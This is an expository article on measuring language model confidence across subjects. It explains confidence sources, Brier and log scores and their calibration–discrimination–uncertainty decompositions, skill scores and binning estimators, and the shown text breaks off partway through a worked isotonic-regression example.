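# Diagnosing language model uncertainty across subjects with Brier and log-score decompositions

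## Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. People ask these models about nearly every subject, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 used as the probability that an answer is correct. If users could trust that number, they would know which answers to act on and which to check.

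A language model's confidence is miscalibrated when it is wrong on average, for example when the model attaches 90% to its answers and only 70% of them are correct. Confidence that is right on average can still lack discrimination, which means that correct and incorrect answers receive much the same confidence, so it is useless for finding the mistakes. Weather forecasters have long issued probabilities of rain, and in 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a penalty for scoring them that researchers now apply to language models. Later work split that penalty, and a logarithmic one often used with it, into separate terms for calibration and discrimination. Analysts who compute those terms separately for subjects such as law, virology or arithmetic can see differences that an overall figure conceals.

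### Where a confidence comes from

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65. Because this product penalizes long answers just for being long, many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.87 here. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the answer's letter alone. Strictly, none of these is the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if a model could word a right answer in five ways, it spreads its probability over all five, and each wording gets only part of it.

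Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the answers of five open models to questions from four datasets and measured the token probability of each answer in several contexts. The average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

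The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. A typical prompt, which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prints in full, shows the model the question and its own proposed answer and requests a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Researchers can get a stated confidence from any model, and it is the only numerical kind that an ordinary user sees. However, it tends to be coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, and on one question set the six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A hybrid method, P(True), has the model judge its answer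 true or false and uses the token probability of "True" as the confidence.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. When the answers are whole phrases, matching them takes a second program. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) scored every pair of answers for similarity of meaning and took the average. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation required, and it gives high confidence to a model that repeats the same wrong answer every time.

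The remaining source is the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A researcher records the activations for a few hundred or thousand questions, marks the model's answers, and fits a classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer is correct. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared such probes with stated confidence in five open models. The probes nearly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on factual and logical questions, and reduced it by less in mathematics. In all three areas, they also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Probes can predict success even before the model starts to write. *No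 Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on trivia, using activations recorded straight after the question. These probes also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions.

Limited access to a model's internals restricts which confidence measures can be used. Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on stated confidence, because their developers do not release the activations. Of the 27 confidence methods in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 require access to the model's internal states.

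### Marking the answers

Every measure of confidence also needs each answer to be marked as correct (1) or incorrect (0). This is easy for multiple-choice questions but harder for written answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that a program requiring an exact match with the reference answer rejects many correct answers. Researchers therefore often use another language model to do the marking.

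Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% relied on automated marking, but only 23% of those compared the automated marks with human ones. Automated marking can be accurate. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a manual audit of 100 answers differed from the judging model's marks in under 6% of cases. But some answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), a grading model sorted answers into four classes. One question had the reference answer 24.8, and "25" counted as partially correct. To score confidence on that question, an evaluator must first decide whether to count "25" as right or wrong.

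### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers to which it gives confidence *p* are correct. It is overconfident if its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Across the six question sets of Michael and colleagues, the models gave 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. The same models were underconfident on easy material. One task was to guess a person's age at death to within a set margin and estimate the chance of success. With a margin of one year, the models gave 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%, and with a margin of twenty years they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

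A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Anyone who acts on those answers will encounter 30 errors, three times the 10 they would expect from the stated confidence.

Now suppose the model assigns 70% confidence to every answer instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) use this case in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* to show the limits of calibration. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 30 wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to have higher confidence than incorrect ones.

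### Two scores that favour the true probability

A proper scoring rule penalizes stated probabilities so that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The two in common use are the Brier score and the log score, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The log score is the mean negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same answer scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 if correct and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if wrong.

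To see why neither can be gamed, let *q* be the true probability that an answer is correct and *p* the confidence stated. The expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over the second term on the right. The first is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. The expected log penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is negative below p = q and positive above it, so the minimum again lies at the true probability. With q = 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 on the log score, while stating 0.9 costs 0.25 and 0.76.

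Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a forecaster with q = 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The Brier and log scores diverge at extreme confidences. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.61, which has no maximum. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the log score infinite. Language models sometimes state 100% confidence, so analysts who use the log score have to cap confidences below 100%, and the choice of cap affects the result.

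### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Most papers on language models report two other measures, one for each failure. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

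Four hypothetical models show how the measures behave. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Two of them give every answer the same confidence. The other two give one confidence to the easier half of the questions, where they get 45 out of 50 right, and a lower one to the harder half, where they get 25 out of 50 right.

| Confidence given | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
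| 90% on everything | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% on everything | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the easier half, 81% on the harder | 0.222 | 0.703 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 90% on the easier half, 50% on the harder | 0.170 | 0.509 | 0 | 0.74 |

ECE does not measure discrimination. The model that gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns about. ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, since it treats both errors alike. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot detect miscalibration. It is 0.74 both for the model that reports 99% and 81% and for the model that reports 90% and 50%, although only the second model's confidences match its accuracy.

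The Brier and log scores both penalize poor calibration and poor discrimination, but each combines the two into one number. Both scores rank the model that reports 70% confidence on everything above the one that reports 99% and 81%, even though a user could find more mistakes with the second model's confidence values. To learn why a score is bad, an analyst has to split it into its calibration and discrimination parts.

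Real models can have poor calibration and poor discrimination at once. Hobelsberger and colleagues gave grade-school arithmetic problems to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Its mean stated confidence was 98.8% and its accuracy 65.1%, with an ECE of 0.335 and an AUROC of 0.548. The model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.838 on problems from the same set, so they contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was largely missing from its stated confidence.

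Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it does not show whether a model's confidence scores match its accuracy. But that depends on the task, since an editor who has time to check one answer in ten only needs the scores to rank the answers correctly by how likely they are to be wrong.

Both measures depend on how their inputs are produced. When Kim and Kang moved from the bare question to the original prompt, the average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it was the better method on average only with the bare question.

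How answers are marked can change which confidence measure ranks highest. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven measures by AUROC, first with human marks and then with automated ones. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered ambiguous questions, P(True) ranked first under human marking. Its average rank was 1.4 under automated judges that agreed well with the human and 6.4 out of seven under those that agreed poorly. Marking errors unrelated to confidence would pull every AUROC toward 0.5 by the same proportion and roughly preserve the ranking, so this reversal suggests that the errors were correlated with confidence. Answer length is one likely cause, because it affects both token probabilities and many automated judges. The comparison used 100 questions, so chance probably explains some of the change in ranking too.

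### One user, one subject

A lawyer who sees "90%" beside an answer about contract law wants to know how often contract law answers marked 90% are right. Developers rarely publish data that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Such figures, where they exist, usually average over many subjects, so overconfidence in one subject can offset underconfidence in another. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects, has a public leaderboard that gives a single calibration error per model. This measure is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps weigh more. The top model answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of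 39 points; the next has 46.5% and 20 points. The lawyer can't tell from these figures how either model performs on legal questions. The sample is also unusual, because a question could enter the set only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. At least for those models, this filter removed questions they had answered correctly, which makes them look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

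Jackson and colleagues do report results by subject, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The differences between subjects are large enough that models from three companies led in different domains. Scores have risen quickly since then. The best overall index in the paper was 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54. But the index counts right answers minus wrong ones and lets a model decline to answer without penalty. It measures whether a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. The models never give a probability, so even the separate result for law can't be used to check the lawyer's 90%.

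## How the two scores split into three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three terms. The first measures miscalibration, the second measures discrimination, and the third depends only on how often the forecast event happened. For a language model, the event is a correct answer, so the third term depends only on the model's accuracy.

### Murphy's derivation

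The derivation starts by grouping all the answers that have the same confidence. Within a group, let p be the confidence, o the fraction of answers that are correct (the observed frequency), and y the outcome of a single answer, either 1 or 0. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, add and subtract o inside the squared error:

(p − y)² = (p − o)² + (o − y)² + 2(p − o)(o − y).

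Both p and o are fixed within the group, and the differences o − y average to zero because o is the mean of the outcomes. The last term therefore vanishes. The middle term averages to o(1 − o), which is the variance of outcomes that equal 1 with frequency o. Averaging over all answers gives

Brier = average of (p − o)² + average of o(1 − o).

This two-term version is older than Murphy's. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) traces it to Sanders in 1963. Its terms are calibration and refinement, and lower is better for both. Refinement is low when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

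Murphy then compared each group with the overall accuracy, a. Across all answers, o has mean a, and o² has mean a² plus the variance of o. So

average of o(1 − o) = a(1 − a) − average of (o − a)²,

and the full result is

Brier = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − a)² + a(1 − a) = MCB − DSC + UNC.

The miscalibration term, MCB, is the mean squared gap between confidence and observed frequency. The discrimination term, DSC, is the variance of the observed frequencies. It is subtracted because separating likely-correct answers from likely-wrong ones improves the score. The base-rate term, UNC, is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Those names are easy to misread, since a higher value of the reliability term means less reliable forecasts.

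The hypothetical model from the previous section reports 99% on the easier half of its questions and 81% on the harder half, and gets 90% and 50% of them right. Its MCB is (0.09² + 0.31²)/2 = 0.052, its DSC is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.040, and its UNC is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Its Brier score is therefore MCB − DSC + UNC = 0.222. The model that reports 70% on everything has MCB and DSC of zero, so it scores 0.210. The first model scores worse, even though its confidence is informative, because its MCB is slightly larger than its DSC. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the same comparison, counting a forecast as useful only if its score is below UNC, which requires DSC to be larger than MCB.

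### What the terms miss

Like ECE, MCB doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so an analyst also needs the overall gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. MCB equals the square of the overall gap plus the variance of the gaps across answers. In the example, the overall gap is 0.20, which accounts for 0.040 of the 0.052. The other 0.012 arises because the model is overconfident by 31 points on the harder half and only 9 on the easier half.

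DSC doesn't depend on direction either. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a forecaster who assigns 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. These forecasts separate the two groups perfectly, so DSC reaches its maximum, UNC. All of the error appears in MCB, which is 1.

The derivation also relies on confidences that repeat. If every answer has a different confidence, every group contains one answer and o is always 0 or 1. MCB then equals the whole Brier score and DSC equals UNC, however good the model is. Stated confidences usually repeat because they are coarse, but token probabilities rarely do, so analysts have to bin them or fit a curve first.

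### The same split for any proper scoring rule

The same split works for every strictly proper score, not only squared error. A score is strictly proper if its expected penalty is lowest only when the forecast equals the true probability. DeGroot and Fienberg derived the split for events with two outcomes, which is enough for answers marked right or wrong. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2009) extended it to any finite number of outcomes.

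Let s(p, q) be the expected penalty for stating p when the true probability is q. Stating q itself gives an expected penalty of s(q, q), which Bröcker calls the entropy, e(q). The additional expected penalty for stating p instead is the divergence, d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q). For the Brier score, the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)².

The average penalty in a group with confidence p and observed frequency o is then e(o) + d(p, o), which is the two-term version again. To get the third term, consider a forecaster who states a for every answer. This forecaster pays e(a) overall, and e(o) + d(a, o) within each group. The average of e(o) must therefore be e(a) minus the average of d(a, o), and substituting this gives

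score = average of d(p, o) − average of d(a, o) + e(a) = MCB − DSC + UNC.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, define the three terms using mean scores, without a formula for the divergence. They compute the mean score of the original forecasts, of recalibrated forecasts (each probability replaced by an estimate of its observed frequency), and of a constant forecast of the base rate. MCB is the original score minus the recalibrated score, DSC is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and UNC is the base-rate score.

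Their example is 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger. The European weather centre's ensemble, a leading system, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. But its DSC was 0.044, higher than the 0.032 and 0.030 of two rival forecasts with better Brier scores. The ensemble scored worse than they did because its MCB was 0.066, about three times theirs. With only 86 days, some of these differences may be chance, but the same pattern is worth looking for in language models, where a confidence measure can score worse than a constant and still contain more information than competing measures.

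### The log score's terms

Applied to the log score, Bröcker's formula produces three quantities from information theory.

UNC is the entropy of the outcomes, −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a). It measures how hard it is to predict whether an answer is correct if you know only the model's accuracy, a. It is 0.693 nats at 50% accuracy, the same as for a fair coin toss, 0.611 at 70%, 0.325 at 90% and zero at 100%.

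MCB is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the extra log penalty that a forecaster expects to pay for stating p when the frequency is o:

o ln(o/p) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − p)).

DSC is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, the average amount by which knowing the confidence reduces the entropy of correctness. It is zero if confidence carries no information about correctness, and it equals UNC if confidence fully determines correctness.

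*Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) writes out both decompositions for a classifier's confidence in its top answer, which is the same situation as a language model's confidence in its own answer. For the four hypothetical models, each with 70% accuracy, UNC is 0.210 on the Brier score and 0.611 on the log score. The other terms are:

| Confidence given | Brier MCB | Brier DSC | Log MCB | Log DSC |
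|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.040 | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% on the easier half, 81% on the harder | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.194 | 0.102 |
| 90% on the easier half, 50% on the harder | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.102 |

The last two models have the same DSC because they sort the questions into the same two groups. In both, the model's confidence gives about a sixth of the information needed to know for certain which answers are right (0.102 of 0.611 nats).

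### Information missing from the confidence number

A model can have an MCB of zero and still be wrong about the chance of success on every question, because each group's frequency is an average. A group may mix questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate this problem from uncertainty that nobody could remove. Let q be the probability that an answer is correct given everything observable about the case. Then for the Brier score,

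Brier = average of (p − o)² + average of (o − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The first term is MCB. The second, the grouping term, is the information lost when everything observable is reduced to one confidence number. The third is irreducible uncertainty. The last two add up to the refinement term of the two-term version. For the log score, the three terms are a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the information that the observable features add once the confidence is known, and the entropy that remains once the features are also known.

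In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, and the forecaster says 50% every time. MCB is zero, the grouping term is 0.16, and the irreducible term is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. Nearly two thirds of the penalty comes from not separating the two groups, which the forecaster could have done. Recalibration would not help, because it would give every case the same new probability. Reducing the grouping term requires a different confidence measure.

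In the previous section, the small Llama model's token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers much better than its stated confidence did, so its stated confidence probably had a large grouping term.

Because q can't be observed, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating it with a powerful reference model. For a language model, a well-calibrated probe on the activations could provide this estimate, though any information the probe misses would make the grouping term look smaller than it is. The irreducible term also depends on what counts as observable. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, the exact wording of the question determines whether the answer is right, so in principle q is always 0 or 1 and the irreducible term is zero. In practice no one can predict the model's errors that well, so it is more useful to ask how much a realistic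 observer could predict.

### Where the two scores disagree

The Brier and log scores agree about which forecasts are perfect, but not about which failures are worst. A model that states 80% when the true frequency is 60% is off by 20 points, and so is a model that states 99% when it is 79%. On the log score the second failure costs more than four times as much:

| Stated | True frequency | Brier MCB | Log MCB |
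|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.040 | 0.105 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.040 | 0.461 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.144 |
| 81% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.031 |

The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while the log score is also sensitive to their ratio. A user told that each answer is 80% likely to be correct expects 20 errors in 100 answers and finds 40, twice as many. A user told 99% expects one error and finds 21, which is 21 times as many, although the difference is 20 errors in both cases.

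The last two rows also show that the log score penalises overstating a 90% chance by nine points nearly five times as much as understating it by the same amount. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves more generally that, of two forecasts equally far from the truth on either side, the log score gives a better score to the more cautious one, which has higher entropy.

*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score is too lenient on unwarranted certainty. In its example, an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who rules the event out gets the better (lower) score. Hoessly (2025) also works out these scores in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Similarly, if a language model's answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating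 100% confidence scores better than stating 75%, even though a user who sees 100% has no reason to check the answer.

Whether this is a defect depends on the use. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit settings where overconfidence is less dangerous. An analyst who picks a score is therefore also deciding how bad it is to be nearly certain and wrong.

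Bröcker shows that if one forecast contains all the information in another, so that someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first, the first has at least as high a DSC under every proper score. Otherwise, which forecast has the higher DSC may depend on the score. In either case, miscalibration can change which forecast scores better overall.

The two scores can disagree about which of a real model's confidence measures is better. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, as an agent that works through a task in steps, and recorded its stated confidence of eventual success at each step. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, the agent succeeded in 84.2% of 2,229 completed tasks. Its stated confidence had a worse Brier score than the token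 probability of its chosen actions (0.178 against 0.148) but a better log score (0.569 against 0.921).

Raghu and colleagues also recalibrated both measures with a fitted logistic curve and scored a constant forecast of the success rate, so the terms can be approximated by the differences that Dimitriadis and colleagues use. Stated confidence has an MCB of about 0.050 on the Brier score and 0.144 on the log score, compared with 0.015 and 0.485 for the action probabilities. DSC is small for stated confidence (0.005 and 0.011) and practically zero for the action probabilities, so stated confidence contains slightly more information by either score. The difference between the two scores' rankings comes only from miscalibration, which is worse for stated confidence on the Brier score and worse for the action probabilities on the log score. This is probably because more of the action probabilities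 were extremely close to 1 on tasks that failed.

### Wrong answers at 100%

The two scores disagree most at 100% confidence, where one wrong answer makes the log MCB infinite unless analysts clip the confidences, meaning they cap them below 100%. A wrong answer at 100% then gets a log score of 4.6 with a cap of 99%, 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%, and 13.8 with a cap of 99.9999%.

The choice of cap can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each get 95 of 100 answers right, one with 100% confidence in every answer and the other with 80%. With a cap of 99%, their log scores are 0.240 and 0.292, so the first model ranks higher. With a cap of 99.9%, the first model's score rises to 0.346 and it ranks lower. The Brier score needs no cap and is 0.050 for the first model and 0.070 for the second.

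Raghu and colleagues capped stated confidence at 99.9999%. On Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents, the model mostly stated 90%, 95% or 100%, and succeeded in 44.3% of 201 tasks. Its log score was 6.35, against 0.687 for a constant forecast, and its Brier score was 0.543, against 0.247. By both scores, the stated confidence was much worse than no information, and this would be true under any reasonable cap. But the log-score gap is so large mostly because each failure at 100% is scored 13.8 nats, and it would be far smaller with a cap of 99%.

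*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, notes that the log score is also no longer exactly proper when probabilities are clipped at a floor of 0.001. A forecaster that believes an event has a 99.95% chance gets the same penalty if the event doesn't happen whether it states 99.95% or 100%, so stating 100% gives it a better expected score.

On the other hand, clipping limits the effect of grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks one of 100 answers as incorrect when the model gave it 99.99%, that mistake adds 0.092 to the mean log score and 0.010 to the Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows in a toy model that when some outcomes are mislabelled, stating the true probability no longer minimizes the expected log score, and that limiting extreme forecasts improves it. Automated graders do make mistakes, so an unclipped log score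 can depend as much on the grader's errors as on the model's forecasts.

The difference also matters for training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines rewarding a model for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. Suppose an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q as its confidence. If the reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, the expected reward is q². This always rises with q, so the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. With the log penalty, the expected reward is q minus the entropy of q. This reward falls until q reaches about 27% and is negative until about 65%. The model would therefore get a higher expected reward from an answer certain to be wrong, reported with 0% confidence, than from one with a 60% chance of being right.

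### Comparing subjects with different accuracy

Raw scores from different subjects are not comparable because UNC varies by subject. Suppose a model gets 90% of its history answers right and states 90% confidence on all of them. Its Brier score is 0.09. In law it gets 60% right, and it states 90% confidence on half of the answers and 30% on the other half, both correctly calibrated. Its Brier score there is 0.15. The law score is worse even though the model's confidence helps a user find mistakes in law and not in history. It is worse only because UNC is higher in law, at 0.24 compared with 0.09 in history.

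The usual remedy is to measure skill relative to the base rate:

skill = 1 − score/UNC = (DSC − MCB)/UNC.

Skill is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for the score from always stating the overall accuracy, and negative for anything worse. In the example, it is 0 for history and 0.375 for law. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) normalizes both the Brier and log scores this way, dividing by the score of a naive system that always outputs the base rates. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) finds a scaled Brier score useful for comparing conditions with different base rates, but less useful for comparing methods within one condition.

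In the results of Raghu and colleagues, the Brier score for stated confidence was about half as large on StrategyQA as on two other benchmarks, almost entirely because the model succeeded more often on StrategyQA. After recalibration, stated confidence scored 0.128 on StrategyQA, 0.243 on Tau2-Bench and 0.242 on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions. The constant forecasts scored 0.133, 0.247 and 0.243, so the skill was about 4%, 2% and less than 1%.

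The same caution applies when comparing two models on the same questions. Weather forecasters for one city all predict the same rain, so they share one UNC, but each language model predicts whether its own answers are correct. A model that gets 90% right therefore has a different UNC from one that gets 60% right, and a lower Brier score may only mean that the model answers more questions correctly.

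A low UNC can mean that a domain is very easy or very hard, because UNC is symmetric around a base rate of 50%. As Hoessly points out, it is 0.09 for base rates of both 10% and 90%. A model that gets 10% of questions right and always gives 10% confidence therefore has the same Brier score as one that gets 90% right and always gives 90% confidence. On a very hard test, UNC rises as models improve, from 0.048 at 5% accuracy to 0.248 at 55%.

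Comparisons of skill can still mislead. Hoessly simulated forecasts for groups of patients whose true risks he knew. When the risks ranged evenly from 0 to 1, forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points had a median Brier score of 0.179. When the risks clustered more around one half, perfect forecasts scored 0.200. The base rate was 50% in both cases, so dividing by UNC would not have corrected the ranking. If all the questions in a domain are about equally hard for a model, even ideal confidence will show little skill.

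Skill is also unstable when UNC is small. At 98% accuracy UNC is 0.0196, so an MCB of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 points, lowers skill by about 0.5. At 50% accuracy the same MCB lowers it by only 0.04. For these reasons it is safer to report MCB, DSC and UNC alongside the skill for each subject.

### DSC and AUROC

DSC and AUROC both measure discrimination, and neither changes if a model inflates all its confidences, as long as their order is preserved and distinct confidences stay distinct. Raghu and colleagues tested this on Tau2-Bench by transforming the probabilities in five ways that kept the ranking of tasks fixed. AUROC was identical by construction, while the log score varied by 5.7 nats. All of that variation would fall under MCB.

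Unlike DSC, AUROC depends on the order of the confidence levels. It falls below 0.5 when wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones, and reaches 0 for the fully reversed forecaster, whose DSC is at its maximum. An analyst who sees a high DSC should therefore check that the observed frequency rises with confidence.

AUROC and DSC also respond differently to accuracy. If a model gives high confidence to 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, its AUROC is 0.80 whatever its accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the model's Brier DSC is 0.090, or 36% of UNC. At 90% accuracy, its DSC is only 0.015, or 17% of UNC, because 69% of its low-confidence answers are now correct too.

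Prati and Johari count this independence from the base rate as an advantage of AUROC, and it does make AUROC better for comparing how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in two subjects. DSC measures a more practical quantity, which is how much information the confidence adds beyond the model's accuracy in that subject. It is also in the same units as MCB, so an analyst can subtract MCB from DSC to see whether that information outweighs the miscalibration in the stated numbers.

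## Estimating the terms from a limited number of answers

MCB and DSC depend on how often answers at each confidence level are correct. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so an analyst has to estimate that frequency from answers with similar confidence. The estimate depends on the number of answers and how the analyst groups them. In a domain of 50 or 100 questions, the estimation error can be larger than the miscalibration.

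### Binning

The usual method is to sort the answers into bins, as for ECE, and apply Murphy's formula with each bin's mean confidence in place of p and its fraction of correct answers in place of o. Suppose a model gives eight answers with confidences of 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 99%, and the first, third and sixth are wrong. Its accuracy is 62.5%, its Brier score is 0.227 and its UNC is 0.234. With the answers split in order of confidence into bins of equal size, the other terms are:

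| Number of bins | MCB | DSC | MCB − DSC + UNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.227 | 0.234 | 0.227 |

The same eight answers give an MCB of 0.022 or 0.227, depending only on the number of bins. The three terms add up to the true Brier score only in the last row, where every answer has its own bin and the terms are meaningless.

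Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, explain the mismatch. Murphy's derivation treats confidence as fixed within a group, but confidences in a bin vary, and this adds two terms:

Brier = MCB − DSC + UNC + V − 2C.

V is the average within-bin variance of the confidences, and C is the average within-bin covariance between confidence and outcome. With two bins, V is 0.007 and 2C is 0.021, so adding V and subtracting 2C lowers the sum from 0.241 to 0.227. C is positive when the more confident answers in a bin are more often right, and binning discards that information. The three terms alone are exact for a model that reports only the mean confidence of each bin.

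Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding the two extra terms to DSC, which makes it less sensitive to the number of bins. In the example, the adjusted DSC would be 0.030 with two bins and 0.052 with four. They tested the idea on 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature. The Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three traditional terms added up to about 0.25.

Small changes in the bins can also change the estimates. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted observed frequency against forecast probability for one set of rain forecasts at Niamey, and the plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different. More data doesn't fully solve this, because estimates from a fixed number of bins generally don't converge to the true frequencies.

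### The CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed CORP, which chooses the bins from the data. It uses isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the outcomes from the confidences. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve. It sorts the answers by confidence, groups those with the same confidence, and uses each group's average outcome as its estimate. Wherever a group's estimate is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and averages all their outcomes. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next.

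For the eight answers, this takes three steps:

| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
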